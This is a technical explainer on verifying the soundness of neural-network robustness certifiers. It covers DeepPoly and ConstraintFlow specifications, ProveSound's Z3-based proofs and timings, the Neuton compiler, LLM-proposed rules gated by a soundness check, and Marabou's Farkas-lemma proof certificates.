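Each line tests a condition and, if it holds, returns the new l, u, L and U in that order. In the last case, the lower bound L is always 0, whereas the original DeepPoly chooses between 0 and the input. The published code uses "> 0" and "< 0" where this version and the paper's explanation use "≥" and "≤". This matters only for a neuron with l = u = 0. The published code sends it to the last case, where the formula divides by zero.

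The specification ends with the flow, which sets the order in which the certifier applies the transformers. DeepPoly's flow runs forward, from lower layers to higher ones. The order can affect how tight the bounds are, but the proofs don't depend on it because ProveSound checks each transformer separately.

ConstraintFlow treats linear expressions as ordinary values. A rule can add two of them, or use a construct called map to apply a function to each term and add up the results. A type checker rejects specifications whose types don't match, such as a rule that returns a linear expression where the shape has a number.

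A specification like this can also be run. Singh and colleagues list a 2025 compiler and runtime for ConstraintFlow specifications on their project page.

### Building the symbolic DNN

For each operation, ProveSound creates a symbolic DNN, a small network of unknowns that stands for the part of any network that the rule involves. For ReLU, it starts with two neurons, an input with value p and an output with value c. It introduces an unknown for each of these values and for every bound in the two neurons' shapes. It then records that the existing bounds are true and that c = max(p, 0).

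The symbolic DNN represents the input p with the same unknown whether p is a pixel or the result of a hundred layers. It does not describe how the network computed p.

An affine neuron has many inputs, so ProveSound creates a list of them, up to a fixed maximum number, along with unknowns for the weights and the bias. It assumes no relationships between the inputs, even though two inputs in a real network might always be equal. The rule therefore has to be right for every combination of values that the bounds allow.

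The assumptions also include existing bounds for the output neuron. In a certifier that makes one forward pass, the neuron has no useful bounds yet, and bounds of minus and plus infinity are trivially true. Other certifiers, such as Vegas, pass over the network more than once. Vegas first computes DeepPoly bounds from input to output and then works backwards, so its backward rules start from neurons that already have bounds.

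### Adding neurons when a rule needs them

At first, ProveSound represents each linear bound by a single unknown number. This is enough for the DeepPoly ReLU rule, which never uses the individual terms of its input's linear bounds. Rules that apply `map` use those terms, so ProveSound expands the symbolic DNN for them.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the ReLU rule. When the input is never negative, DeepPoly sets the output's upper line to p. The variant instead takes the input's own upper line and replaces every neuron in it with that neuron's bound. This is faster but slightly less precise. To execute the rule, ProveSound has to write the input's upper line as a sum, for example

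Uₚ = r₀ + r₁n₁ + r₂n₂.

The coefficients r₀, r₁ and r₂ are new unknowns, and n₁ and n₂ are new neurons with their own shapes. ProveSound assumes that the new neurons' bounds are true, but assumes nothing about where the neurons are in the network. The example has two new neurons to keep it readable, but in general the user sets the number.

The rule's new upper line is then

r₀ + (r₁U₁ if r₁ ≥ 0, otherwise r₁L₁) + (r₂U₂ if r₂ ≥ 0, otherwise r₂L₂).

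This is sound. The input is never negative, so c = p, and p ≤ Uₚ by assumption. Replacing each of n₁ and n₂ with its upper bound when its coefficient is positive, or its lower bound when its coefficient is negative, cannot decrease the sum. The new line is therefore at least Uₚ, which is at least c.

ProveSound finds the places that need expansion by analysing the text of the rule before executing it. Some tools for analysing programs with lists and trees similarly create a part of the data structure only when the program reads it. Those tools are designed around the known structure of lists and trees, but ProveSound has to allow for any arrangement of neurons without loops.

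### The question for the solver

Once the symbolic DNN has all the necessary neurons, ProveSound executes the rule on the unknowns, which produces formulas instead of numbers. Where the rule branches, the formula includes both outcomes and the condition that determines which one applies.

The definition of soundness given earlier compares sets of values. A set lies inside another if each of its members does, so ProveSound can check a single arbitrary member. For each case of a rule, the question becomes whether the following implication is always true:

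If the case's condition holds, the old bounds are true, c is the operation's result, and the new bounds are those the rule computes, then the new bounds are true for c.

ProveSound uses Z3 to search for values that make the implication false. If Z3 proves that there are none, the rule is sound in that case. If Z3 finds such values, they form a counterexample to the rule, consisting of specific bounds and an input value for which a new bound is wrong.

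A counterexample to a rule shows which operation is at fault, whereas a false certificate does not. It consists of only a few numbers, so a developer can substitute them into the formula by hand.

### The unstable ReLU case by hand

The last case of the ReLU rule, where the bend lies inside the input's range, shows what Z3 has to establish. The assumptions are

l < 0 < u, l ≤ p ≤ u, and c = max(p, 0).

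ProveSound also assumes that the input's linear bounds are true, but this case does not need them. The rule returns 0 and u as the new numeric bounds, 0 as the lower line and

U = u(p − l)/(u − l)

as the upper line. Z3 must rule out a violation of any of these four bounds.

Three of them are easy to prove. Since c is the larger of p and 0, it is never negative, so both lower bounds hold. It is also at most u, because p ≤ u and 0 < u.

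The upper line is the inequality already proved on paper for DeepPoly. For 0 ≤ p ≤ u, c equals p and the gap is

U − p = l(p − u)/(u − l),

which is never negative, because neither l nor p − u is positive. For p < 0, c is 0, and U is at least 0 because p ≥ l. No step depends on the size or layout of the network.

The rule with the wrong sign has the upper line

U′ = up/(u − l) + ul/(u − l) = u(p + l)/(u − l).

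When l = −1, u = 3 and p = 3, all the assumptions hold and c = 3. But the supposed upper bound, U′ = 3 × 2/4 = 1.5, is less than c, which is enough to reject the rule.

Z3 might well return different numbers, because the faulty rule is wrong throughout this case. For p ≥ 0,

c − U′ = −l(p + u)/(u − l),

which is always positive, and for p < 0 the difference is −u(p + l)/(u − l), which is positive too. The faulty line lies below the graph of ReLU for every l < 0 < u and every p in the range. ProveSound checks the bound itself, so a large final margin cannot hide the error.

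ProveSound's check may cover bounds that never occur in practice. For example, DeepPoly computes the number l from the linear bound L, but its shape does not include this relation, so ProveSound does not assume it. A rule that relied on the relation would fail the check even if the certifier were sound for every network. For the rule to pass, its author would have to add the relation to the shape's constraints, and ProveSound would then require every rule to preserve it.

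### From single rules to a whole network

A solver query covers one application of one rule, while a certifier may apply its rules millions of times. Induction over the neurons shows that sound rules make the whole analysis sound. Since the network has no loops, its neurons can be ordered so that each one comes after its inputs. The certifier starts with true bounds on the inputs, and each rule application then gives one more neuron true bounds and leaves the others unchanged. The same proof works for a network of any depth, because extra layers only add more steps.

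By the same argument, a rule may use bounds from distant parts of the network. When the certifier applies the rule, all the earlier bounds are already true, whether they belong to a direct input or to a neuron twenty layers back.

ProveSound's approach requires a proved rule for every operation in the network. Some complicated layers don't need their own rules. An attention layer, for example, combines simpler operations such as additions and multiplications of two neurons, so a certifier can process it with the rules for those operations. Certifier designers still write direct rules for some combined operations because these can give tighter bounds, but they then have to prove each direct rule separately.

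### Back-substitution as a loop

DeepPoly's affine rule is harder to check than its ReLU rule, because its numeric bounds come from back-substitution. In ConstraintFlow, the function that computes the lower bound has this form:

```
backsubs_lower(e, n) =
  e.traverse(backward, priority, false, replace_lower){e <= n}
   .map(concretize_lower)
```

The construct traverse carries out the loop, moving backward through the network from an expression e. In each round, the priority function selects which neurons to replace, and replace_lower replaces each one with a linear bound, L or U depending on the sign of its coefficient. The stopping condition is "false", so the loop continues until it reaches the input layer. Then map substitutes numeric bounds for the remaining neurons.

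A designer can change these settings without rewriting the rest. Stopping after a few layers saves time but gives looser bounds. According to Singh and colleagues, replacing neurons in layer order gives more precise results than following one path to its end, but the single-path order is easier to run in parallel.

The proof that the loop always ends uses a binary number with one digit per neuron. The neurons are numbered so that each has a higher number than its inputs, and higher-numbered neurons get digits of higher value. A digit is 1 if its neuron still has to be replaced and 0 otherwise. When the loop replaces a neuron, its digit becomes 0 and some digits of lower value may become 1. For example, if the fifth digit from the right changes from 1 to 0, the number loses 16, and the four digits below it can add back at most 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. The number therefore falls in every round,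 and since it cannot fall below zero, the loop must end.

But the number of rounds depends on the network, so ProveSound cannot write out the whole loop as a formula. Writing out ten rounds, for example, would prove the rule only for shallow networks.

### The invariant and its two checks

The user therefore has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true however often the loop runs. In the code above, the invariant is the part in braces, e <= n. This means the current expression e is never greater than the value of the neuron n whose lower bound the certifier is computing. For upper bounds, the invariant is e >= n.

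The small network used earlier to explain DeepPoly illustrates the second invariant. To find an upper bound on x₇ = x₅ + x₆, the certifier replaced x₅ + x₆ by back-substitution, first with 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2 and then with x₁ + 2, and finally applied the numeric bounds to get 3. For the input x₁ = −1, x₂ = 0, the neurons x₃ and x₄ are both −1, so ReLU makes x₅, x₆ and therefore x₇ equal to 0. On this input the successive expressions equal 0, 1, 1 and 3, none of which is below the true value of x₇.

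ProveSound does not take the invariant on trust. It puts two questions to the solver:

- Is the invariant true before the loop starts?
- If it is true before a round, is it still true afterwards?

The first question is easy to answer for DeepPoly's lower bound. The loop starts from the affine formula of n, which equals n, so e ≤ n.

For the second question, ProveSound takes an arbitrary expression e = c₀ + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … with new unknowns for the coefficients and the neurons. It assumes that e ≤ n and that the bounds of all these neurons are true. One round replaces a term cᵢnᵢ with cᵢLᵢ if cᵢ ≥ 0, and with cᵢUᵢ if cᵢ < 0. Neither replacement can increase the term, so the new expression e′ satisfies e′ ≤ e ≤ n and the invariant still holds. Together the two checks cover a loop of any length, just as the induction over neurons covers a network of any depth.

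Singh and colleagues' formula for the second check appears to contain a slip. It replaces a term when the stopping condition is true and keeps the term when the condition is false, but their definition of the loop does the reverse. DeepPoly's stopping condition is always false, so the formula as printed would leave every term of a DeepPoly expression unchanged, and the check would accept any replacement function. The surrounding explanation describes the check correctly.

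If both checks succeed, ProveSound replaces the loop's result with a new expression that has unknown coefficients, and assumes only that this expression satisfies the invariant. The rest of the rule is then easy to verify. The last step of backsubs_lower replaces each remaining neuron with its lower or upper numeric bound, again choosing whichever makes the term smaller. The resulting number is at most e, which is at most n, so it is a valid lower bound on n.

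A badly chosen invariant can't make ProveSound accept an unsound rule, though it can make the proof of a sound rule fail. If the user wrote e ≤ n − 1, the first check would fail because e equals n at the start. The weaker invariant e ≤ n + 1 would pass both checks, but it would only show that the computed bound is at most n + 1, and the proof needs it to be at most n. In both cases ProveSound would reject a sound rule, and the user would have to find a better invariant.

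The checks also make it harder to get an unsound rule past ProveSound by leaving a constraint out of the shape. If DeepPoly's shape did not require U to be an upper bound, the ReLU rule with the wrong sign would pass. But the affine rule would then fail the second check on its loop, because back-substitution uses U as an upper bound wherever a coefficient is negative.

### Contracts for outside solvers

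Some certifiers, such as RefineZono and Vegas, call an optimisation solver during their calculations to compute numeric bounds. In ConstraintFlow, the expression solver(minimize, e₁, e₂) stands for the smallest value e₁ can take under the constraints e₂.

ProveSound cannot execute the outside program on unknowns, so it uses a contract, a statement of what the program's answer must satisfy. It introduces a new unknown x for the answer and assumes that

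e₂ ⇒ x ≤ e₁.

Whenever the constraints hold, the answer is at most e₁ for a minimum and at least e₁ for a maximum. ProveSound also uses Z3 to check whether the constraints can all hold together, because a problem with contradictory constraints has no minimum.

For instance, a rule might compute a neuron's lower bound x by minimising the neuron's value under the bounds of all earlier neurons. The actual values in any run of the network satisfy those bounds, so the contract guarantees x ≤ n for the neuron's actual value n, which makes x a true lower bound.

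The true minimum is a value that e₁ reaches or comes arbitrarily close to, but the contract doesn't require this, so it would also allow an answer of minus one million. This does no harm for most rules, because soundness only requires that a lower bound is not too high. A rule that relied on the exact minimum would fail the check, even if it were sound.

ProveSound assumes the contract and does not check that the optimisation program satisfies it. If the program stops early and returns a number slightly above the minimum, the certifier's bound can be wrong even though ProveSound has verified the rule. The proof also would not cover a fault in the connection between the certifier and the optimisation program, such as the one Marabou's developers suspect.

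### Matching the symbolic DNN to real networks

The argument so far assumes that a few unknowns can represent a part of any network. Singh and colleagues prove this in the 2025 paper by defining when a symbolic DNN matches a real one. Their definition requires that some values for the unknowns reproduce everything the certifier has stored about the real neurons.

In their example, a neuron n in a real network has numeric bounds −1 and 3, the lower line 4 + 5n₁ + 6n₂ and the upper line 3 − 2n₁. ProveSound has expanded only the upper line, which it writes as r₀ + r₁n₁ + r₂n₂, so r₀ = 3, r₁ = −2 and r₂ = 0. These coefficients must be the same for all values of n₁ and n₂, because the certifier stores one line for all inputs. The lower line is still a single unknown, and its value may change with n₁ and n₂. The definition therefore requires choosing the constants first, then arbitrary values for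 the neurons, and last the values of the unexpanded lines.

The proof then compares the certifier's execution with ProveSound's, step by step. At the start, the symbolic DNN contains only a neuron and its inputs, and it matches the corresponding part of any network within the size limits. Singh and colleagues show that the two still match after ProveSound adds neurons, and after the certifier executes a rule on numbers while ProveSound executes the same rule on unknowns. Any violation in a real network would therefore also appear among the unknowns, so if Z3 proves that there is none among the unknowns, the real network cannot have one.

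### The two theorems

The soundness theorem for ProveSound combines these steps. If ProveSound verifies a well-typed specification, then running it on any network within the limits of the verification gives bounds that satisfy the shape's constraints at every neuron. A specification is well-typed if it passes the type checker. Passing also guarantees that the specification finishes running on any finite network.

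A solver query has to be finite, so ProveSound needs two limits, which the user chooses before verification starts. The first is the maximum number of neurons in the previous layer, and thus the maximum number of inputs an affine neuron can have in the query. The second is the maximum number of terms in a linear expression or an expression with ε's. ProveSound covers "any" network in the sense that neither limit restricts the number of layers, so the total number of neurons can be arbitrarily large. A network with a wider layer than the query allows falls outside the theorem, even if the same rule would obviously work there.

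The second theorem is a completeness result for well-typed specifications that use neither traverse nor solver. If executing such a specification on every network within the limits gives bounds that satisfy the shape's constraints, ProveSound can prove it sound. A failed proof for such a specification therefore means that its rules are unsound.

DeepPoly's ReLU rule meets this condition because it contains only arithmetic and case distinctions, but its affine rule does not because it uses back-substitution. When ProveSound rejects a rule with a loop, the rule may be unsound or the invariant may be too weak, and the user cannot tell which from the theorem. The same uncertainty applies to rules that call an outside solver. The soundness theorem covers both kinds of rule, so an accepted rule with a loop has the same guarantee as one without.

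The completeness theorem also assumes that the solver can reach an answer. For rules built from addition, multiplication, division and comparisons of real numbers, a general method always finds one, though its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. The activation functions sigmoid and tanh involve exponentials, and for these there may be no method that always works. ConstraintFlow can express rules for both functions, but Singh and colleagues do not verify them. They suggest that a later version could do so with solvers that allow a small numerical error.

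## What the ProveSound experiments showed

Singh and colleagues ran ProveSound on the rules of seven published certifiers, on rules they modified or designed themselves, and on faulty copies of both. ProveSound accepted every published rule for which they report a proof time. Most proofs took a few seconds, but some rules for wide layers and pooling took several minutes.

### The certifiers and the set-up

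The published certifiers differ in what they store for each neuron. IBP (interval bound propagation) stores only two numbers, a lower and an upper bound. DeepPoly and CROWN add linear bounds, and they count as one certifier in the results. DeepZ uses expressions in ε instead of linear bounds, and Hybrid Zonotope adds a separate error term for each neuron. RefineZono combines these expressions with constraints that it passes to an outside solver. Vegas adds backward rules to DeepPoly's. For ReLU, the backward rule uses the bounds on the output to tighten the bounds on the input. For example, if the output lies between 1 and 2, so does the input.

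Singh and colleagues ran Z3 on a laptop processor, an Intel i9-11900H, with 64 GB of memory. They allowed pooling layers up to 10 inputs, the most that existing certifiers handle at a time, and affine layers up to 2,048. Linear expressions could also have up to 2,048 terms.

The short DeepPoly listing in the paper's main text allows a division by zero when l = u = 0. The full specification in the appendix avoids this by testing for l ≥ 0 and u ≤ 0, so such a neuron falls under the first case and never reaches the division.

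### How long the proofs took

The table shows how many seconds Z3 took to prove the correct rule and to find a bug planted in a copy of it. Building the query took less than a minute in every case.

| Certifier | ReLU, proof | ReLU, bug | Affine, proof | Affine, bug | MaxPool, proof | MaxPool, bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.49 | 0.36 | 541 | 184 | 4.1 | 0.25 |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 1.5 | 0.07 | 890 | 9.8 | 197 | 1,396 |
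| DeepZ | 0.53 | 0.34 | 855 | 833 | 365 | 1,781 |
| RefineZono | 0.98 | 0.07 | 330 | 153 | 376 | 1,452 |
| Vegas (backward) | 0.58 | 0.22 | 25 | 26 | – | – |
| Hybrid Zonotope | 1.0 | 0.34 | – | – | 11 | 2.9 |

A dash means there was no separate rule to check. Vegas has no published backward rule for pooling, and Hybrid Zonotope handles affine layers through its rules for simpler operations.

Z3 took less than a second for 21 of the 30 proofs of simple operations (ReLU, addition, multiplication, and the maximum or minimum of two neurons) in Singh and colleagues' table, although they write that it can verify these operations in fractions of a second. The DeepPoly proofs took between 1.5 and 2.8 seconds for every simple operation except addition, and the proof of RefineZono's multiplication rule took 17 seconds.

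Affine rules take much longer, and the width of the layer seems to be the main reason. Singh and colleagues attribute the longest proof time in the study, DeepPoly's 890 seconds, to the extra queries for the back-substitution loop. But IBP's affine rule, which has no loop or linear bounds, still took 541 seconds at the same width. Vegas's backward rule took only 25 seconds, probably because it leaves the calculation to an outside solver whose answer ProveSound assumes is correct.

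Singh and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper on ConstraintFlow that verifying a certifier takes a few minutes. In the ProveSound experiments, DeepPoly's affine rule alone took about 15 minutes to verify. This is still little time, because a user has to prove a rule only once, and the proof then applies to every network within the limits.

MaxPool, which outputs the largest of its inputs, is slow to verify for a different reason. DeepPoly's rule in ConstraintFlow checks whether any input has a lower bound at least as high as every other input's upper bound. Such an input must be the maximum, so both of the output's lines can equal it. If there are several, the rule takes their average. This is correct because any two of them satisfy l₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ l₂ ≥ u₁ ≥ l₁, so their bounds are all equal and the inputs have the same fixed value. If there is none, the rule uses two constants, the highest lower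 bound and the highest upper bound.

With ten inputs there are 90 such comparisons, and the proof has to hold for every combination of results. DeepZ and RefineZono took almost twice as long as DeepPoly. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the "there exists" in the DeepZ and RefineZono constraints. IBP uses only the two constants and took four seconds.

### Modified and new certifiers

Developers often change a published certifier to make it faster, and the original pen-and-paper proof no longer covers the version they run. Singh and colleagues specified two variants of DeepPoly to show that ProveSound can check such changes.

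BALANCE Cert stops back-substitution after two layers instead of continuing to the input. The bounds remain true because the loop invariant holds after every round. REUSE Cert stores the linear bounds from earlier back-substitutions and reuses them for later layers. The stored bounds are extra members of the shape, so ProveSound must prove them true as well.

Singh and colleagues report that both variants passed, but the proof times are unreliable. For each variant, the paper prints the same nine numbers in two tables, one for affine, MaxPool and ReLU and the other for three different operations. One set is almost certainly a copying error, probably the first, because it lists 1.9 seconds for BALANCE Cert's affine rule, which is hard to reconcile with 890 seconds for DeepPoly.

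A third certifier, SymPoly, allows more lower lines for ReLU than DeepPoly does. When ReLU's bend lies inside the input's range, DeepPoly uses either 0 or x as the lower line. Any line cx with 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 is also a valid lower bound, because it is at most x when x ≥ 0 and at most 0 when x < 0. SymPoly writes the slope c as (1 + ε)/2, where ε can be any number from −1 to 1, and ProveSound verifies all these slopes with one proof. α-CROWN, which adjusts each neuron's slope by gradient descent, uses a similar rule. The mathematical argument for SymPoly also applies to the adjusted slopes, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

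PolyZ runs DeepPoly and DeepZ side by side and keeps the tighter numeric bound for each neuron. If both lower bounds are true, the larger one is true too.

Singh and colleagues also wrote rules for five functions that existing certifiers did not support: ReLU6, absolute value, HardSigmoid, HardTanh and HardSwish. HardSwish is 0 below −3, x above 3, and x(x + 3)/6 in between. DeepPoly's new rule uses the function's minimum, −3/8 at x = −1.5, as a lower bound. The main text's definition of HardSwish has a minimum where the standard function has a maximum, but this is a misprint, because the appendix implements the standard function.

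According to the paper, most rules for these functions can be "verified (or disproved) within 1 second". Z3 found the planted bug within a second in all 40 cases but proved only 15 of the 40 correct rules that fast. The slowest proof took 5.3 seconds.

### What the planted bugs measure

Singh and colleagues created faulty rules with a program that made four kinds of random changes. It replaced an operation with a similar one, such as + with − or max with min. It also swapped members of the shape, such as l and u, swapped functions that take the same inputs, and swapped a neuron with its predecessor.

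For simple operations, Z3 usually found a bug faster than it proved the correct rule. For pooling, finding the bug often took longer. Z3 took seven times as long to find the bug in DeepPoly's MaxPool rule as to prove the correct version, and the slowest search, for a bug in RefineZono's MinPool rule, took 1,799 seconds. A developer who has waited five minutes for a pooling proof therefore cannot yet tell whether the rule is sound.

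The tables give one bug-finding time per rule, but not the number of faulty versions Singh and colleagues tried or the share ProveSound rejected. Measuring that share would mainly test ProveSound's code, because by the soundness theorem the procedure never accepts a rule that is unsound for a network within the size limits.

A more useful figure would be the share of real certifier mistakes that are in the rules. Random changes to a formula resemble typing errors, but the experiment cannot show how common such errors are in practice. The two faults that SoundnessBench exposed, in auto_LiRPA and Marabou, do not seem to have been in the rules.

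### Networks that the proofs do not cover

The proofs apply to networks of any depth but not of any width. A fully connected layer between two sets of 2,048 neurons has about 4 million weights. Singh and colleagues also timed affine rules at widths from 32 to 8,192, and the largest width corresponds to 67 million weights.

These limits cover many networks in research on certification, but not all image networks. A fully connected layer that reads a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, more than the 2,048 used for the times in the table, and one that reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. The theorem does not extend to these widths, though there is no particular reason to expect an affine rule to fail there, since each further input only adds another term of the same form.

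More seriously, the proofs leave out sigmoid and tanh because both involve exponentials. The verified rules for addition and multiplication also cover only part of the calculation in attention layers, which normally use exponentials to turn scores into weights.

The appendix still prints DeepPoly rules for sigmoid and tanh, and they contain mistakes. Let σ be the sigmoid function. When l ≤ 0, DeepPoly's lower line starts at the left end of the graph and rises with the smaller of the graph's slopes at the two ends. The slope of σ at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), but the printed code has 1 − σ(x). For l = −1 and u = 1, the resulting line is

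0.269 + 0.269(x + 1).

At x = 1, this supposed lower bound reaches 0.807, but σ(1) is 0.731. With the correct slope of 0.197, the line would reach 0.662, which is a true lower bound.

The lower line for tanh uses slopes calculated for the sigmoid. When the input ranges from 2 to 4, the line reaches 1.07 at the right end, although tanh is always below 1. Both mistakes may just be slips in the listing, but they are the same kind of error that the researchers planted in other rules, and they went unnoticed in the two rules that Z3 could not check.

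ConstraintFlow also describes the bounds of one neuron at a time. In the small network used earlier to explain DeepPoly, the outputs of the two ReLU neurons satisfy x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2, but bounding x₅ and x₆ separately gave an upper bound of 3 on their sum. Some certifiers, such as PRIMA, use joint constraints like this to be more precise. Singh and colleagues mention joint constraints as a possible extension, along with rules that treat an affine layer and the following ReLU as a single step.

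### The specification and the library code

ProveSound's most important limit is that it checks a specification, not the libraries people run, such as ERAN and auto_LiRPA. Z3 proved DeepPoly's average-pooling rule sound in 0.36 seconds, but the average-pooling code in auto_LiRPA was wrong. In ConstraintFlow, the rule is given a list of inputs and only has to bound their average. auto_LiRPA also has to work out which neurons belong to each pooling window, and the error was in that step.

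A specification can also differ from the certifier it is named after. The appendix's DeepZ rule for a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u returns

u/2 + (u/2)ε,

with a new unknown ε. For l = −1 and u = 3, this is 1.5 + 1.5ε, which means only that the output lies between 0 and 3. The original DeepZ keeps the connection to the input x and returns 0.75x + 0.375 + 0.375ε. Both rules are sound, but the original is the one that makes DeepZ more precise than plain intervals. The proof, and its time of 0.53 seconds, apply to the simpler rule.

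Nobody has shown that the code in ERAN or auto_LiRPA computes what the ConstraintFlow specifications describe. The ProveSound researchers and one new colleague have since generated executable code from the specifications instead of verifying those libraries.

### Turning a specification into a program

*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* presents this compiler, called Neuton. Neuton takes a ConstraintFlow specification and produces a Python program that can run on any network built from the operations in the specification. The paper's eight specifications are each 11 to 67 lines long.

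The translation is difficult because ConstraintFlow describes one neuron at a time, while a fast program has to process entire layers using tensors, which are arrays with any number of dimensions. A specification doesn't define how to line up those dimensions. Suppose a program multiplies the list (1, 2) by a two-by-two table of ones. The rows of the result are both (1, 2) if the program matches the list to the columns, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) if it matches the list to the rows. Both versions run without an error, but only one is correct, and the other can produce false bounds.

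Common tensor libraries handle such cases by a fixed convention. Neuton instead tracks what each dimension stands for, such as the neurons of the current layer or the terms of a linear expression, and uses this to line up the tensors. It then replaces slow sequences of operations with faster equivalents. For example, it can turn repeated copying, multiplying and adding into one matrix multiplication.

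Another replacement turns the choice "x if b holds, otherwise y" into b·x + (1 − b)·y, where b is 1 or 0. The new formula computes both x and y, even though it uses only one, so Neuton leaves the choice as it is if either branch contains a division. For example, in DeepPoly's ReLU rule, a neuron with l = u = 5 belongs to the first case, but computing the third case as well would mean dividing by u − l = 0.

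The compiler is verified only in part, and only by written proofs like the ones ProveSound was meant to replace. One theorem states that the translated program gives every neuron in a layer the same bounds as the specification would. Others state that the replacements leave the results unchanged and that Neuton's special format for sparse tensors (those in which most entries have the same default value) gives the same answers as an ordinary one. These theorems cover the translation method, not the Python code that carries it out. The theorem about the final Python program also assumes that every call to the tensor library works correctly.

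A mistake like the one in auto_LiRPA could therefore still happen. For convolutional layers, Neuton's tensor library stores the weights once, along with the distance the window moves. If a programmer handled that distance wrongly, the rule would still pass ProveSound and the theorem about the translation would still be true, but the program's bounds could be false.

Generating the code does not make it slow. The researchers ran eight certifiers on 32 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 200 seconds per network. The table shows the generated programs' average speedup over three hand-written libraries. The CROWN-IBP certifier combines intervals with linear bounds, and IVAN is a library from the same research group.

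| Library | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERAN | – | – | 24.7 | 13.3 |
| IVAN | 2.7 | – | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| auto_LiRPA | 3.0 | 1.0 | – | 0.73 |

ERAN timed out in 30 of its 64 runs, while the generated programs finished all of them. The comparison with auto_LiRPA matters more, because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT rely on that library. For DeepPoly, auto_LiRPA was faster, partly because of optimisations that Neuton does not implement, but the program generated from a verified specification still ran at about three-quarters of auto_LiRPA's speed.

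Users would lose more by giving up α,β-CROWN altogether, because neither the ProveSound experiments nor Neuton covers its whole procedure for tuning bounds and splitting problems.

The experiments also measured the new certifiers' precision and speed, which a soundness proof cannot show. Singh and colleagues had described PolyZ as more precise than both DeepPoly and DeepZ. When the compiled version (now called PolyZono) ran on the 32 networks, its measured precision was exactly the same as DeepPoly's, and it was slower on every network. Its individual bounds may still be tighter, but this did not change the results. REUSE Cert was faster than DeepPoly on 24 networks, but its mean precision was 53%, compared with 74% for DeepPoly.

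SkipPoly, a new design, goes back two layers at a time during back-substitution. It was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them. Designers can now try such ideas by editing a few lines. For example, changing one line limits how many layers DeepPoly goes back. On networks trained to resist attacks, going back further improved precision only for the first few layers, so going all the way back to the input was unnecessary.

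### Rules written by a language model

Automatic checking makes it possible to have a program propose new rules. Singh and colleagues pointed out in the ProveSound paper that their work provides what this requires: a language for writing candidate rules, an exact definition of what each candidate computes, and a test of its soundness.

*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* uses a large language model to write the code for abstract transformers in neural network certifiers. The system accepts the code only if it is sound for every combination of input bounds. Testing the code on examples cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many combinations, and each can represent infinitely many neuron values.

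The check makes the origin of a rule matter less. A language model may propose many wrong formulas before it finds a sound one, but a wrong formula wastes only computing time if the check rejects it. Human designers can also try an uncertain idea without first working out a proof.

A soundness check alone would accept useless rules, such as one that always returns infinite bounds, so a search also needs to measure how tight the bounds are. The check also depends on a correct definition of the operation. If the checker used the misprinted definition of HardSwish, it would accept rules that are sound for the misprinted function and reject correct rules for the real one.

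## Proofs checked separately for each answer

ProveSound's proofs hold for every network within their size limits, but they do not cover the code that people run. Another approach leaves the certifier's rules and code unverified and checks its answers one at a time. With each "proved" answer, the certifier writes a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning. A separate program, the proof checker, uses this record to confirm the answer. This works even if the certifier has bugs, because a false answer can't have a valid certificate.

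*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a position paper, argues that certifiers are usually too complex and too heavily optimised to verify directly. A checker can be much simpler, so verifying it is more realistic. Developers of SMT solvers adopted proof checking for each answer earlier, for the same reason.

### Why "proved" needs a certificate

Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but a certifier's report that a property holds comes with no such evidence unless the developers build it in. This evidence can also be much larger than a counterexample. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, even for ReLU networks with simple bounds on their inputs and outputs. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false. If every true property also had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would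 be equal. Whether they are is an open question, and they may well differ, so some true properties may have no short certificate in any format.

### A certificate for one neuron

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proof certificates to Marabou, and they knew of no earlier certifier that produced them. Marabou searches for a counterexample by splitting the problem into cases, according to whether a ReLU neuron is active (its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input) or inactive (its input is at most 0 and its output is 0). The neuron is linear within each case, so Marabou can use methods for linear constraints. If no case contains a counterexample, the property is true.

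Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], h = ReLU(x), and the claim is that h < 2. A counterexample would need h ≥ 2, which is the same as −h ≤ −2. The certificate splits on the neuron and derives a contradiction in each case by adding up inequalities:

| | Active case | Inactive case |
|---|---|---|
| From the ReLU | h − x ≤ 0 | h ≤ 0 |
| From the input region | x ≤ 1 | not needed |
| From the supposed counterexample | −h ≤ −2 | −h ≤ −2 |
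| Sum | 0 ≤ −1 | 0 ≤ −2 |

Both sums are impossible, so neither case contains a counterexample. The two cases cover every possible x, so h < 2 holds on the whole region. Checking this takes only a few additions.

A theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that this method works for any number of linear inequalities. If they have no common solution, you can multiply each by a nonnegative number and add the results to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. In the example, all the multipliers are 1. Conversely, if such multipliers exist, the inequalities have no common solution, because true inequalities can't add up to a false one. A certificate therefore only needs to list the multipliers, and the check doesn't depend on how the certifier found them.

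A false claim has no such certificate. In the earlier wrong-sign example, x could be as large as 3, and the faulty certifier reported that h stays below 2. In the active case, the three inequalities now add up to 0 ≤ 1, which is not a contradiction. No other multipliers can give one either, because x = h = 3 satisfies all three. The faulty certifier would still report a proof, but a correct checker would reject any certificate it supplied.

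### How Marabou builds the proof

Marabou represents a network by a list of variables V, with equations A·V = 0 and bounds l ≤ V ≤ u. It uses the Simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to check whether any V satisfies both the equations and the bounds. If none does, Marabou splits no further, and that case becomes a leaf of the proof tree. The certificate for a leaf is a vector w with one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a single linear expression, which must equal 0 in any solution. It then uses the bounds to calculate the largest value the expression can take. If that value is negative, the leaf has no solution.

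For the active case above, the equation is h − x = 0 and the multiplier is −1. This gives x − h, which is at most 1 − 2 = −1. In the inactive case, h has a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 0, so the certificate only has to identify h.

If the multiplied equations don't cancel exactly, the checker includes the leftover terms when it calculates the largest value, so a slightly inaccurate w often still works.

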